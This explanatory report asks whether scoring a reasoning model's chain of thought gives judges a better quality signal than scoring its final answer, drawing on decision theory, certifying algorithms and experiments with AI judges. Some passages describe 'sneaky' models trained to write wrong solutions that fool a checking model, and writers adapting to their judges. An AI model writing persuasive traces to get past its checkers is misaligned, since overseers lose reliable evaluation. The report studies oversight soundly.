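# Does scoring a model's chain of thought give a better quality signal than scoring its final answer?

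## What is scored, and what counts as quality?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. This working is called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. People who train, compare or rely on such models usually judge an output by checking whether the answer is right. A judge can also read the trace, which contains false starts, intermediate results and often passages where the model rechecks its work. It seems plausible that reading it would tell the judge more about the quality of the output, but whether it does depends on which text the judge reads and on what "quality" means.

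A model is asked how many minutes a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15 the same day. A reader can see the model's work in three forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 215 |
| Trace with a self-check | 9:40 to 13:40 would be 4 hours, so 240 minutes. The train gets in 25 minutes before that. 240 − 25 = 215. Let me check by counting up: 20 minutes to 10:00, 180 more to 13:00, then 15. 20 + 180 + 15 = 215. Good. |
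| Explanation for the user | The journey takes 215 minutes: 20 minutes from 9:40 to 10:00, three hours from 10:00 to 13:00, and 15 minutes more to 13:15. |

The model wrote the explanation afterwards for a reader, though it looks like working. It leaves out the subtraction that first gave 215 and presents the check as the method. That does no harm here, but grading the explanation is not the same as grading the trace. In older studies the two are often the same text, because models without a separate thinking phase put their working straight into the reply.

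### What the judge sees

In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide a model's work on a problem into a query, a reasoning trace and a final answer. The query is the whole input, including any documents a search tool has fetched. The trace is the intermediate text, and the final answer is the short result that follows, such as a number, a name or an option letter.

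A judge is the person or model that scores another model's output. In answer-only scoring, the judge sees the question and the final answer. In answer-plus-trace scoring, the judge also sees the trace. In trace-only scoring, the judge sees the question and the trace but not the final answer. This is hard to arrange because the result can also appear within the trace, as "215" does twice before the end of the trace above. The experimenter has to blank out the result wherever it occurs, and even then a judge can calculate it from the remaining steps.

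A judge can give the whole trace one verdict, point to the first wrong step, or grade each step in light of the steps before it. Grading by step needs a rule for where a step ends. Sentence breaks and blank lines are the simple choices, but Lee and Hockenmaier warn that step size then varies with the format of the model's training data. Some teams train models specifically for grading. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model gives a single score for whether the solution ends in a correct answer.

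The passage that begins "Let me check" is a self-check, meaning text presented as verification of the model's own work. This one is confirmatory because the result stays at 215. It would have been corrective if the first result in the trace had been 225 and the count had then exposed the error.

"Chain-of-thought judging" can mean either that the judge reads the trace of the model under test or that the judge writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict. The survey describes judges of the second kind. Some are general language models prompted to reason step by step about the work they are judging. Others are "generative verifiers", which write a rationale and then turn it into a number through a small added output layer.

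What the judge sees and whether it reasons before giving a verdict are independent choices. A judge can see only the final answer, "215", and reason about it for a page, or read the entire trace and reply with one word. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one helped. If reasoned verdicts on traces beat one-word verdicts on bare answers, the gain may come entirely from the judge's own reasoning, because a judge that works out the journey time itself has little need for the subtraction in the trace.

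### Three things a score can aim at

The simplest target is a correct answer, meaning one that matches an answer key. If the key lists 215, an answer of 225 is wrong. This is also how researchers most often measure reasoning ability.

Sound reasoning is a more demanding target, and one that takes some unpacking. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in use into four groups, which the train problem can illustrate:

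- Groundedness asks whether a step agrees with the query. A trace that starts from 9:30 fails it.
- Validity asks whether a step contains an error. "240 − 25 = 225" fails it.
- Coherence asks whether earlier steps have supplied what the present step needs. "Now subtract the 25" fails it if the 25 comes from nowhere.
- Utility asks whether a step helps to reach the correct answer. "9:40 is in the morning" is true and gets nobody any closer.

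Groundedness, validity and coherence concern the soundness of the reasoning. Utility is more closely tied to the correctness of the answer, since one common measure scores a step by the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Estimating that chance requires only an answer key, not human reading of the steps, so it is easy to do on a large scale. However, a false step can score well if the model tends to recover from it.

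Human labels for soundness are not fully reliable either. Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence inherently subjective, and cite a near-trivial step ("A part of something is present in that something") that one group of annotators marked as necessary and another as unnecessary.

Open-ended work, such as an essay, a business plan or a research proposal, has no answer key and usually no short final answer. Answer-only scoring therefore means judging the finished product without reading the chain of thought. Scores have to be checked against the opinions of readers or experts, or against how the work fares later. When a judge is counted wrong on an essay, its score differs from that of a panel whose members may disagree among themselves.

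A score that measures one of these targets well can measure another badly. Suppose a trace runs: "9:40 to 13:40 is 4 hours, so 250 minutes. The train gets in 35 minutes before that. 250 − 35 = 215." The correct calculation is 240 − 25, which is also 215, so the two errors cancel. A judge that only checks the final answer against the key accepts this output despite the faulty reasoning. A judge that reads the trace closely would notice the errors, but rejecting the output for them means rejecting a correct answer. In the opposite case, the steps are sound until the last line, where 240 − 25 becomes 225. A step-by-step grader would give that trace nearly full marks even though its answer is wrong.

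Right answers with faulty working are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of model solutions in which people marked the errors. Among its solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, 51.8% of those with correct answers had invalid reasoning. This figure dates from 2024 and covers the hardest problems in the collection, so it may not hold for current models or everyday questions. But it is high enough that, on such problems, a judge's success at spotting bad reasoning has to be reported separately from its success at spotting wrong answers.

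The gap between the quality of the trace and the quality of the answer could be wider for open-ended work. A trace might show the model considering five outlines and rejecting four, and the essay might still be dull. A judge who scores that trace is partly scoring effort that isn't in the essay the reader receives.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

When there is an answer key, a judge who must accept or reject each answer can make two kinds of error: a false pass, which is accepting a wrong answer, and a false rejection, which is rejecting a correct one. How much each contributes to the total number of errors depends on the base rate, the share of all the judged answers that are correct.

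Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Three imaginary judges score the answers.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | False passes | False rejections | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Careful | 81 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 89% | 85% |
| Lenient | 88 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 92% | 69% |

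The judge that accepts everything has done no judging and scores 90%, because 90% of the answers are correct. The careful judge catches eight of the ten wrong answers and scores a point lower. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the average of two shares, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers + wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers)

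On this measure, the careful judge scores ½ × (81/90 + 8/10), or 85%. At any base rate, accepting everything gives ½ × (1 + 0), or 50%, and rejecting everything or tossing a coin also gives 50%.

The lenient judge matters most for experiments on traces. Suppose the careful and lenient rows describe the same judge before and after reading persuasive traces. Plain accuracy has risen from 89% to 92%, which a study could report as a benefit, but the judge now accepts six of the ten wrong answers, up from two. When most answers in a set are correct, anything that makes a judge more trusting tends to raise plain accuracy, whether or not the judge has become better at telling right from wrong.

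Balanced accuracy weights false passes and false rejections equally, although a wrong drug dose that gets through usually does more harm than a right one sent back for review. It also doesn't show how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. When 90 answers in 100 are correct, the careful judge accepts 83, of which 2 are wrong. On harder questions, where only 20 answers in 100 are correct, the same judge accepts 18 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 85%, but nearly half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Readers can't work this out unless a study reports the base rate and both kinds of error.

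Many judges give a grade, say from 0 to 10, and whoever uses the grade chooses the cut-off for acceptance. Some uses, such as best-of-N selection, need no cut-off. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N solutions to one question and keeps the one with the highest score, so the judge only has to rank a good solution above the bad ones. A judge that gives scores far too high can still do this well if it inflates them all by about the same amount.

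### Who can read a raw trace

All of this assumes that the judge has access to the trace, but for most leading commercial models in late 2026, only the developer does. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers that covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. By default these models return no thinking text, and a programmer who asks for some gets a summary written by a different model. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and offers a summary on request. Google's *Pensando*, the Portuguese edition of its cloud guide, lists the Gemini 4 models and describes thought summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes the same arrangement for Grok 4.7, with the full reasoning available only in encrypted form.

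Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the main exception. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. DeepSeek (2026) also released the weights of its V4 models in April, so a laboratory can run them on its own machines and keep the full chain of thought. OpenAI's hosted models do not provide raw traces, but its open-weight model does, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with them.

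A summary is a poor substitute for a trace in grading. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, which is probably enough for a user who wants to follow the model's approach. But a slip such as 240 − 25 = 225 is hardly a key idea, and a summarizer could omit or correct it. Summaries can also obscure how a model checks its work. In a sample summary published by Google, a Gemini model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 by factoring, then confirms that x = −2 with the quadratic formula, by completing the square and by substitution. A judge with only this text cannot tell how much checking the trace contained, or whether the model made and fixed a mistake. Outside researchers who want to score the traces themselves therefore have to use open-weight models. If they score a commercial model's summaries instead, their results depend on the summarizer as well as the judge.

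## Why could a trace tell a judge more than the answer alone?

A judge who sees a raw trace has everything an answer-only judge has, plus a lot of extra text. The simplest argument for scoring traces, that more information can't hurt because a judge can ignore it, holds for an ideal judge but can fail for a real one. A better argument is based on what the extra text contains. In this section, "quality" means a correct answer, with a few stated exceptions.

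### An ideal judge can't lose

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines when one source of evidence is more informative than another. Source A is at least as informative as source B if, for every decision someone might face, any average loss achievable with B is also achievable with A. One way to prove this is to show that someone who doesn't know the truth could produce B from A, for instance by adding noise or discarding part of A.

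A judge has to decide whether an answer is correct. A judge given the question, trace and answer can delete the trace without knowing whether the answer is correct, which leaves exactly what an answer-only judge sees. So a judge who makes the best possible use of all three does at least as well as any answer-only judge. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible truths, as here, the comparison comes down to the two kinds of error. Whatever an answer-only judge's rate of false rejections, the ideal judge with the trace can match it and have no more false passes.

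The theorem guarantees only that an ideal judge does at least as well with the trace as without it, which would be true even if the trace were a page of random digits. The judge does better only if some traces change the verdict. The theorem also leaves out the effort of reading the trace, and it assumes the judge knows how often each kind of trace accompanies correct and wrong answers.

### Real judges can

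Someone who collects data often has to hand it to a decision maker with a fixed procedure, such as a regulator with a prespecified test or a prediction model whose training has ended. A language model with a fixed grading prompt is in much the same position. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, split the expected loss in such cases into two parts:

loss with the actual judge = loss with an ideal judge who has the same data + cost of the actual judge's departures from the ideal

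Adding a trace can't raise the first part. It can raise the second, and sometimes by more than the first part falls.

Suppose accepting a wrong answer carries a loss of 4 and rejecting a correct one carries a loss of 1. The best policy is to accept only answers that are more than 80% likely to be correct, but this judge accepts anything above 50%. From the answer alone, the judge correctly estimates a 45% chance that it is correct and rejects it, for an expected loss of 0.45. Reading the trace is equally likely to move that estimate to 60% or to 30%. At 60% the judge accepts, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. At 30% the judge rejects, with an expected loss of 0.3. The average is 0.95, more than double the loss without the trace, even though the judge read every trace correctly. A judge using the 80% threshold would reject in both cases, keeping the expected loss at 0.45.

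For judges whose verdict depends only on the correct probability, Iqbal and Rainforth also prove that more information is always safe if and only if the curve of the judge's expected loss against that probability is concave. A curve is concave if no straight line between two points on it passes above it. In the example, the line from 30% to 60% passes well above the curve at 45%.

Limited skill and attention are harder to fix than a bad cut-off. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person reviewing a language model's claims. It assumes that the reviewer's chance of carrying out a check correctly rises with effort and expertise and falls exponentially with cognitive load, the amount of material the reviewer must read and keep in mind. Reading a long trace in one pass puts a heavy cognitive load on the reviewer.

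The worked example is a claimed product of two matrices. Multiplying the matrices again is an exact test, but under the assumed load a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could pass with a probability of up to 6.2%. A randomized test instead multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results. It misses a wrong product up to half the time but is much easier to do. Five such tests, with the same total effort, lower the bound on false passes to 3.3%. However, a slip in any of the five can cause a correct product to be rejected, so the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products falls to 91.1%. The advantage also depends on the assumed loads. If the load of the full multiplication were halved, it would meet the 5% target too.

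Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 66.9% of the correct initial answers unchanged and 14.9% of the wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0% of the correct ones and 32.1% of the wrong ones. The simulations had no answer-only condition, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the supporting text. They do suggest that a judge that is useful on easier questions can be useless on harder ones.

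A judge can also be wrong about the writer. Someone who has mostly read traces by careful writers will take a tidy trace as strong evidence, even from a writer whose wrong answers look just as tidy. A two-state example in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) also applies here. Suppose a judge gains 20 by accepting a correct answer, loses 30 by accepting a wrong one, and gains nothing by rejecting. Accepting is then worthwhile only if the answer is more than 60% likely to be correct. The judge starts at 50% and would reject. A trace with no visible error should raise the probability to about 56%, which is still too low. A judge who over-reacts and raises it to 62.5% accepts the answer, and loses 1.875 on average each time.

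Under-reacting to a trace is safer than over-reacting to it. A judge who moves only part of the way towards the right probability misses chances to accept good answers but, as Whitmeyer explains, is never worse off on average than with no extra information. A judge who is unsure how to read a particular model's traces therefore loses less by discounting them than by trusting them too much.

The last difficulty is that Blackwell's comparison takes the link between truth and text as given, but a writer who benefits from acceptance can change it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained "helpful" writers to produce correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and "sneaky" writers to produce wrong solutions that would fool it. During training, people judging under time limits became more accurate on the helpful writers'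 solutions and less accurate on the sneaky writers' solutions.

An ideal judge who knew the writer's habits could still ignore the trace and rely on the answer, as long as the answers stayed the same. But the answers may also change once the writer adapts to the judge. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that in some two-player communication games, a receiver who learns more before hearing from the sender can end up strictly worse off. Even if trace scores were informative before training, that therefore doesn't settle what happens when developers train a model on them.

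### Working that makes checking cheap

Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime and answers "no". A judge who sees only that answer and checks it by hand has to look for a divisor, and trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions to get to 83. If the trace contains the line "83 × 97 = 8,051", the judge can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without trusting the model or knowing how it found the factors.

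Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate or witness. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011), in *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs for complex tasks should always supply one, and they trace the idea partly to a bug. In 1991 LEDA, a library of algorithms, gained a program for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent the developers a network that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The developers took days to find the error. They then changed the program so that with each "no" it also outputs one of two patterns, found in the network, that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

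A user of the improved program has to understand why those two patterns rule out a flat drawing, but not the much harder proof that every non-planar network contains one of them. Finding a certificate can take far more skill than checking it, which is the main reason to expect that a trace could help a judge who is weaker than the writer.

A certificate can even support a claim that no better answer exists. Alkassar and colleagues describe a dating service that wants to arrange as many pairs as possible. A program might report that five pairs is the maximum and give each client a number as a certificate, which lets a judge confirm the claim without trying every arrangement. In their example, every permitted pair either includes one of four clients labelled 1 or joins two of the clients labelled 2. Each client can be in only one pair, and there are too few clients labelled 2 to form more than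 one pair, so no arrangement has more than five. The judge still has to run the whole check, and an earlier published version of LEDA's checking program left out the test that no client appears in two pairs.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give a definition that covers these cases. A writer's solutions are checkable if some judge exists who meets two conditions:

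- Completeness: the judge accepts every solution by this writer that has a correct answer.
- Soundness: the judge rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it and however persuasive it is.

A fluent trace that convinces the judge may satisfy only completeness. The line with the factors also satisfies soundness, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a prime. Kim and Lee distinguish checkability from correctness, since a writer can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the rest.

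Models seldom write ordinary traces to be checked, and the useful line may be buried in pages of abandoned attempts or missing. Training a model to write checkable solutions has lowered its accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues named the legibility tax. Their checkable model scored about 60% on school mathematics, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained for both correctness and checkability got 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Still, if a certificate is what helps the judge, one in an explanation written afterwards would help as much as one in the original trace.

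For many answers, neither the trace nor the answer contains a certificate, meaning a proof that is easier to check than the problem is to solve. If a model is asked whether 8,053 is prime, which it is, a typical trace would list 24 failed divisions. A judge who wants to be sure that way has to redo them all, which is the same work as solving the problem. Essays and research proposals are even further from having certificates because they have no answer key, and Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work and contested judgments from their guarantees.

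A judge can check some answers without a trace. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example, in which someone is given the product of two 1,000-digit primes and asked to recover them. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Whether the judge needs the trace can depend on how the question is asked. If a user asks for the factors of 8,051, the judge can check the answer by multiplying them. But if the user asks whether 8,051 is prime, the factors appear only in the trace.

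Factual recall is the opposite case, because a judge can't check either the answer or the trace by working it out. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that weaker judges accepted more wrong answers after seeing traces. In one of its examples, a model was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, but the answer key has 1957. In its trace, the model named a car and a first dealership, dated both to 1958, and mentioned that some sources give 1957 before settling on the later year. A judge who doesn't know the date now has several claims to look up instead of one. The claims agree, but they come from the same memory, so their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right.

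The extra claims in a trace occasionally help a judge gauge how much the model knows about the subject. In the other example, a model had to name the woman in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It gave the wrong name, and its trace placed the song on the wrong album. A judge who knows the band's albums but not the video would have reason to doubt the answer after reading the trace, but not after seeing the name alone. This only works for judges who already know something about the subject, and a trace with the right album and the wrong woman would have made the wrong name more believable to them.

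### Doing a check and reporting one

The Green Day trace also contains the words "Let me make sure", but they are followed only by the same name, so the judge has nothing to redo. In the train-journey trace, a similar phrase introduced a count of the minutes, which the judge can redo. A sentence such as "I have verified this" reports a check without showing it, so its value as evidence depends entirely on how often such sentences accompany correct answers compared with wrong ones.

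In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the remark "checked" appears in 90% of the traces with correct answers and 80% of those with wrong answers. The judge can also run a test on the written solution, which 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones pass. Both signals occur in 90% of the correct cases, so the test is more informative only because it occurs less often in the wrong ones.

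| Evidence | Correct answers with it (of 700) | Wrong answers with it (of 300) | Chance of being correct with it | Chance of being correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Checked" remark | 630 | 240 | 72% | 54% |
| Passed test | 630 | 30 | 95% | 21% |

Bayes' rule gives the same figures. It multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the evidence's frequency among correct answers to its frequency among wrong ones.

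- For the remark: 7/3 × 0.9/0.8 = 2.625, or about 72%.
- For the test: 7/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 21, or about 95%.

Nine in ten correct solutions have the remark, and nine in ten pass the test. The two signals differ only in how often wrong solutions have the remark or pass the test, so they would appear equally good in a study of correct solutions alone.

The remark carries a little information, but it may be of no use. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best policy is to accept any answer that is more likely than not to be correct. Even answers without the remark are correct 54% of the time, so the judge accepts everything and is right 70% of the time. Accepting only the answers with the remark would lower that to 69%, while accepting only the answers that pass the test would raise it to 90%.

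A check written in the trace isn't always a good test, however. This one could catch an arithmetic slip but not a misreading of the question. If the model had misread the train's arrival time as 13:25, the subtraction and the count would both have given the same wrong answer, 225.

A trace also doesn't necessarily show every check that the writer could have made. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim has a known minimum chance of failing it, whatever the model writes. Their example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the organizer lists 100 requirements and draws one at random to check, a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, it takes more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule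 to 5%. But if the model picks which sessions to compare, the organizer no longer knows the minimum chance of catching a conflict, since the model may have picked sessions that don't clash. Questions that only ask the model to clarify something don't count as evidence in this scheme, though they can help the organizer decide where to look.

A judge should therefore treat the checks in a trace as suggestions about what to test. The judge should redo them in case they were reported falsely, and run other checks in case the trace left some out.

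### When the claim should hold

If these arguments are right, scoring the answer and trace together should beat scoring the answer alone in some settings but not in others. The predictions below are about the judge's balanced accuracy in deciding whether the answer is correct, with its instructions and effort held fixed.

1. The gain should be largest where the bare answer is hard to check and the trace contains something that is much easier to verify than the problem is to solve. It should be close to zero for Sudokus, factorizations and other answers that a judge can test directly.
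2. On factual recall, a judge with no reference to consult should accept more answers of both kinds after reading the traces, with little or no gain in balanced accuracy. Judges who know the neighbouring facts, or can look them up, should do better.
3. For a given set of problems, the gain should be greatest for judges of middling skill. A very weak judge can't follow the working, and one who can easily solve the problem has little need of it.
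4. Deleting sentences that merely report a check should cost a competent judge almost nothing. Deleting the calculations that the judge could have redone should remove much of the gain.
5. A judge who has learned to read one model's traces should lose accuracy on those of another model, or of the same model once it has adapted to the judge. The loss should be smaller for judges who redo the checks than for judges who go by the tone of the trace.
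6. Long traces should help more when the judge can test small parts separately than when the judge must read everything and give one verdict, provided that each part is easy enough to make up for the extra chances of a slip.

If the goal is to measure whether the reasoning is sound, scoring the trace along with the answer should almost by definition work better than scoring the answer alone, at least when the judge can follow the steps. For essays and other open-ended work, a trace should help mainly where it reveals something the judge can check, such as an invented source or a miscalculated budget.

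## Do judges decide more accurately when they see the trace?

In most experiments so far, AI judges accept more answers when they can read the trace, and many of these extra answers are wrong. Some strong judges become stricter instead, and judges that reason before they decide may become slightly more accurate. In this section, "quality" means whether the answer is correct.

### One-word verdicts on factual questions

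Tu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces and answers. Up to ten models then judged each set of answers twice, first with only the question and answer and then with the trace added. Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong judges, partly because these three did best when answering factual questions themselves. They class the other seven, from the Qwen3, Llama and GLM families, as weak.

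The questions came from four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (answers that combine several facts), GSM8K (school math word problems), and MATH-500 (competition math problems).

The judges had to reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, which left them no room to work anything out. A judge that thought an answer was probably right should still have replied "uncertain", so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the judge thought the answer was wrong.

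The table shows the verdicts on Qwen3-8B's 500 answers to Natural Questions, of which 116 (23.2%) were correct. In each cell, the first figure is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer plus the trace. The agreement column comes from Tu and colleagues, and the other three columns are calculated here from their results. They define "overconfidence" as the proportion of incorrect answers that a judge accepts, but their printed figures only add up if they are shares of all 500 answers. The calculation therefore divides them by the share of wrong answers, and treats false rejections the same way.

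| Judge | Agreement with the answer key | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 67% → 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0% → 36.4% | 50% → 81% | 16% → 6% | 67% → 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.4% → 36.8% | 75% → 80% | 5% → 6% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6% → 28.4% | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% | 56% → 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 68% → 60% |
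| GLM-4-32B | 52.0% → 35.8% | 61% → 83% | 3% → 1% | 68% → 58% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 78% → 64% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 81% → 74% |

All seven weak judges did worse on both measures when they saw the trace. Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of the wrong answers with the trace, up from half without it. It also rejected fewer correct answers, 5 instead of 18, but this didn't make up for the additional wrong answers it accepted.

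For Claude, the two measures moved in opposite directions. With the trace, it accepted 29 wrong answers instead of 110, but rejected 51 correct answers instead of 11. Its total mistakes fell from 121 to 80, so its agreement with the key rose. Its balanced accuracy fell because the extra rejections made up more than a third of the correct answers.

Which measure matters more depends on the share of answers that are correct. If Claude's two error rates stayed the same on other sets of questions, and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, showing it the trace would help only where less than about 38% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions is well below that, but accuracy in most uses of current models is probably well above it. Someone who acts only on accepted answers might still prefer the stricter judge, since 69% of the answers Claude accepted with the trace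 were correct, up from 49% without it.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only judge in the table whose balanced accuracy rose with the trace. On HotpotQA, the other factual dataset, its balanced accuracy fell from 73% to 62%, mainly because it rejected 68% of the correct answers after reading the traces, up from 38%. GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 73%. All nine judges with consistent printed figures for HotpotQA had lower balanced accuracy with the trace.

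Some of this may come from asking judges whether they are "certain", a vague threshold that Claude in particular seems to have applied unevenly. Without traces, it accepted 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions but only 11.8% of Qwen3-32B's, although the larger model was correct more often. If a judge's strictness can vary that much without traces, a moderate change after adding them is weak evidence about their effect. The increase in false passes among the weak judges is harder to attribute to the wording, because it is large and nearly all of them show it.

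### When most answers are correct

When Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, graded its own answers on GSM8K, it agreed with the answer key 75.2% of the time without the trace and 94.6% with it. This gain may not mean that the trace helped it tell right answers from wrong ones, because 94.0% of the answers were correct and a judge that accepted all of them would have done almost as well.

With the trace, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly everything. It rejected only 1 of the 470 correct answers, down from 112 without the trace, and accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Its balanced accuracy, again by this report's calculation, fell from 68% to 57%. The rise from 12 false passes to 26 is large, though smaller differences between judges on GSM8K mean little because the set has only 30 wrong answers.

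MATH-500 allows a cleaner comparison, because Tu and colleagues also built a balanced subset with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers. On the full set, Qwen3-8B's agreement with the answer key rose slightly when it saw the trace, from 85.0% to 86.6%. On the balanced subset, it fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. Five of the six judges did worse with the trace on that subset. GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, Claude from 63.6% to 62.1%, and Qwen3-14B from 80.0% to 56.4%. Only Llama-3.1-8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

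This counts against the prediction that traces should help most on problems whose working is easy to check, but it isn't a very fair test. A line of algebra is easier to check than the whole problem only if the judge can work through it, and a judge that must reply with one word can do little more than form an impression.

The verdicts are also fairly noisy. On GSM8K, Claude switched from accepting to rejecting on 14% of the questions after reading the traces. Its false rejections still fell from 32.2% to 27.8% of the set, so it must have switched from rejecting to accepting on about 18%. Tu and colleagues sampled the verdicts with some randomness, so Claude would probably have changed some of them even if it had read the same text twice.

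### The writer matters as well as the judge

Strong judges were reasonably good at rejecting wrong answers when they saw Qwen3-8B's traces, but not when they saw DeepSeek-V3.1's. On Natural Questions, 46.4% of DeepSeek's answers were correct. When the judges saw only the answers, GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong ones and Claude accepted 12%. When they also saw the traces, GPT-4o accepted 87% and Claude accepted 63%. Balanced accuracy fell from 88% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 90% to 57% for Claude, while the four other judges ended up between 50% and 54%.

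Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong. That would fit the pattern, but they didn't test it, and the two sets of answers differ in other ways. Llama-3.1-8B judged DeepSeek's answers without the traces at a balanced accuracy of 79%, but reached only 56% on Qwen3-8B's, so DeepSeek's wrong answers must have been much easier to spot to begin with.

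Even so, this is probably the study's most worrying result for anyone who plans to score traces. Strong judges looked fairly safe when the writer was a small model, but people most want to check outputs from the best models available.

A judge might also be more lenient towards traces it wrote itself. To test this, Tu and colleagues had the three Qwen3 models answer a question and then, in the same reply, say whether they were certain. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers this way. As an outside judge, it passed 61.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers when it saw the traces and 53.7% when it didn't. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, and Qwen3-32B was slightly stricter with itself than an outside copy was. This test therefore shows little sign of favouritism, since the models judged the traces they had just written much as they judged traces they had just read.

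In this experiment, reading the trace did Qwen3-8B almost no harm, a result that Tu and colleagues don't dwell on. Its agreement with the key stayed at about 63%, and its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 66% to 68%, whereas it had lost 12 points in the main experiment. The prompt may explain this, because it asked the writer to state how sure it was. If the outside judges read traces written for that prompt, those traces may have expressed more doubt than usual. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

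### What the judges react to

A natural trace differs from a bare answer in many ways. To separate some of them, Tu and colleagues inserted four general-knowledge statements into Qwen3-8B's traces for Natural Questions. The statements were true but irrelevant to the question, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions, some or all of the statements were false, such as the claim that the orbit takes 100 days.

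| Judge | Natural trace | True statements at the start | True statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The figures are the share of all answers that each judge accepted. The answers were the same in every column, and 44.8% of them were correct. Starting the trace with irrelevant facts about the solar system affected these judges far too much, although an ideal judge might trust the model a bit less for it. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1.0% of the answers when the trace began with the true statements, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the correct ones. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the correct answers.

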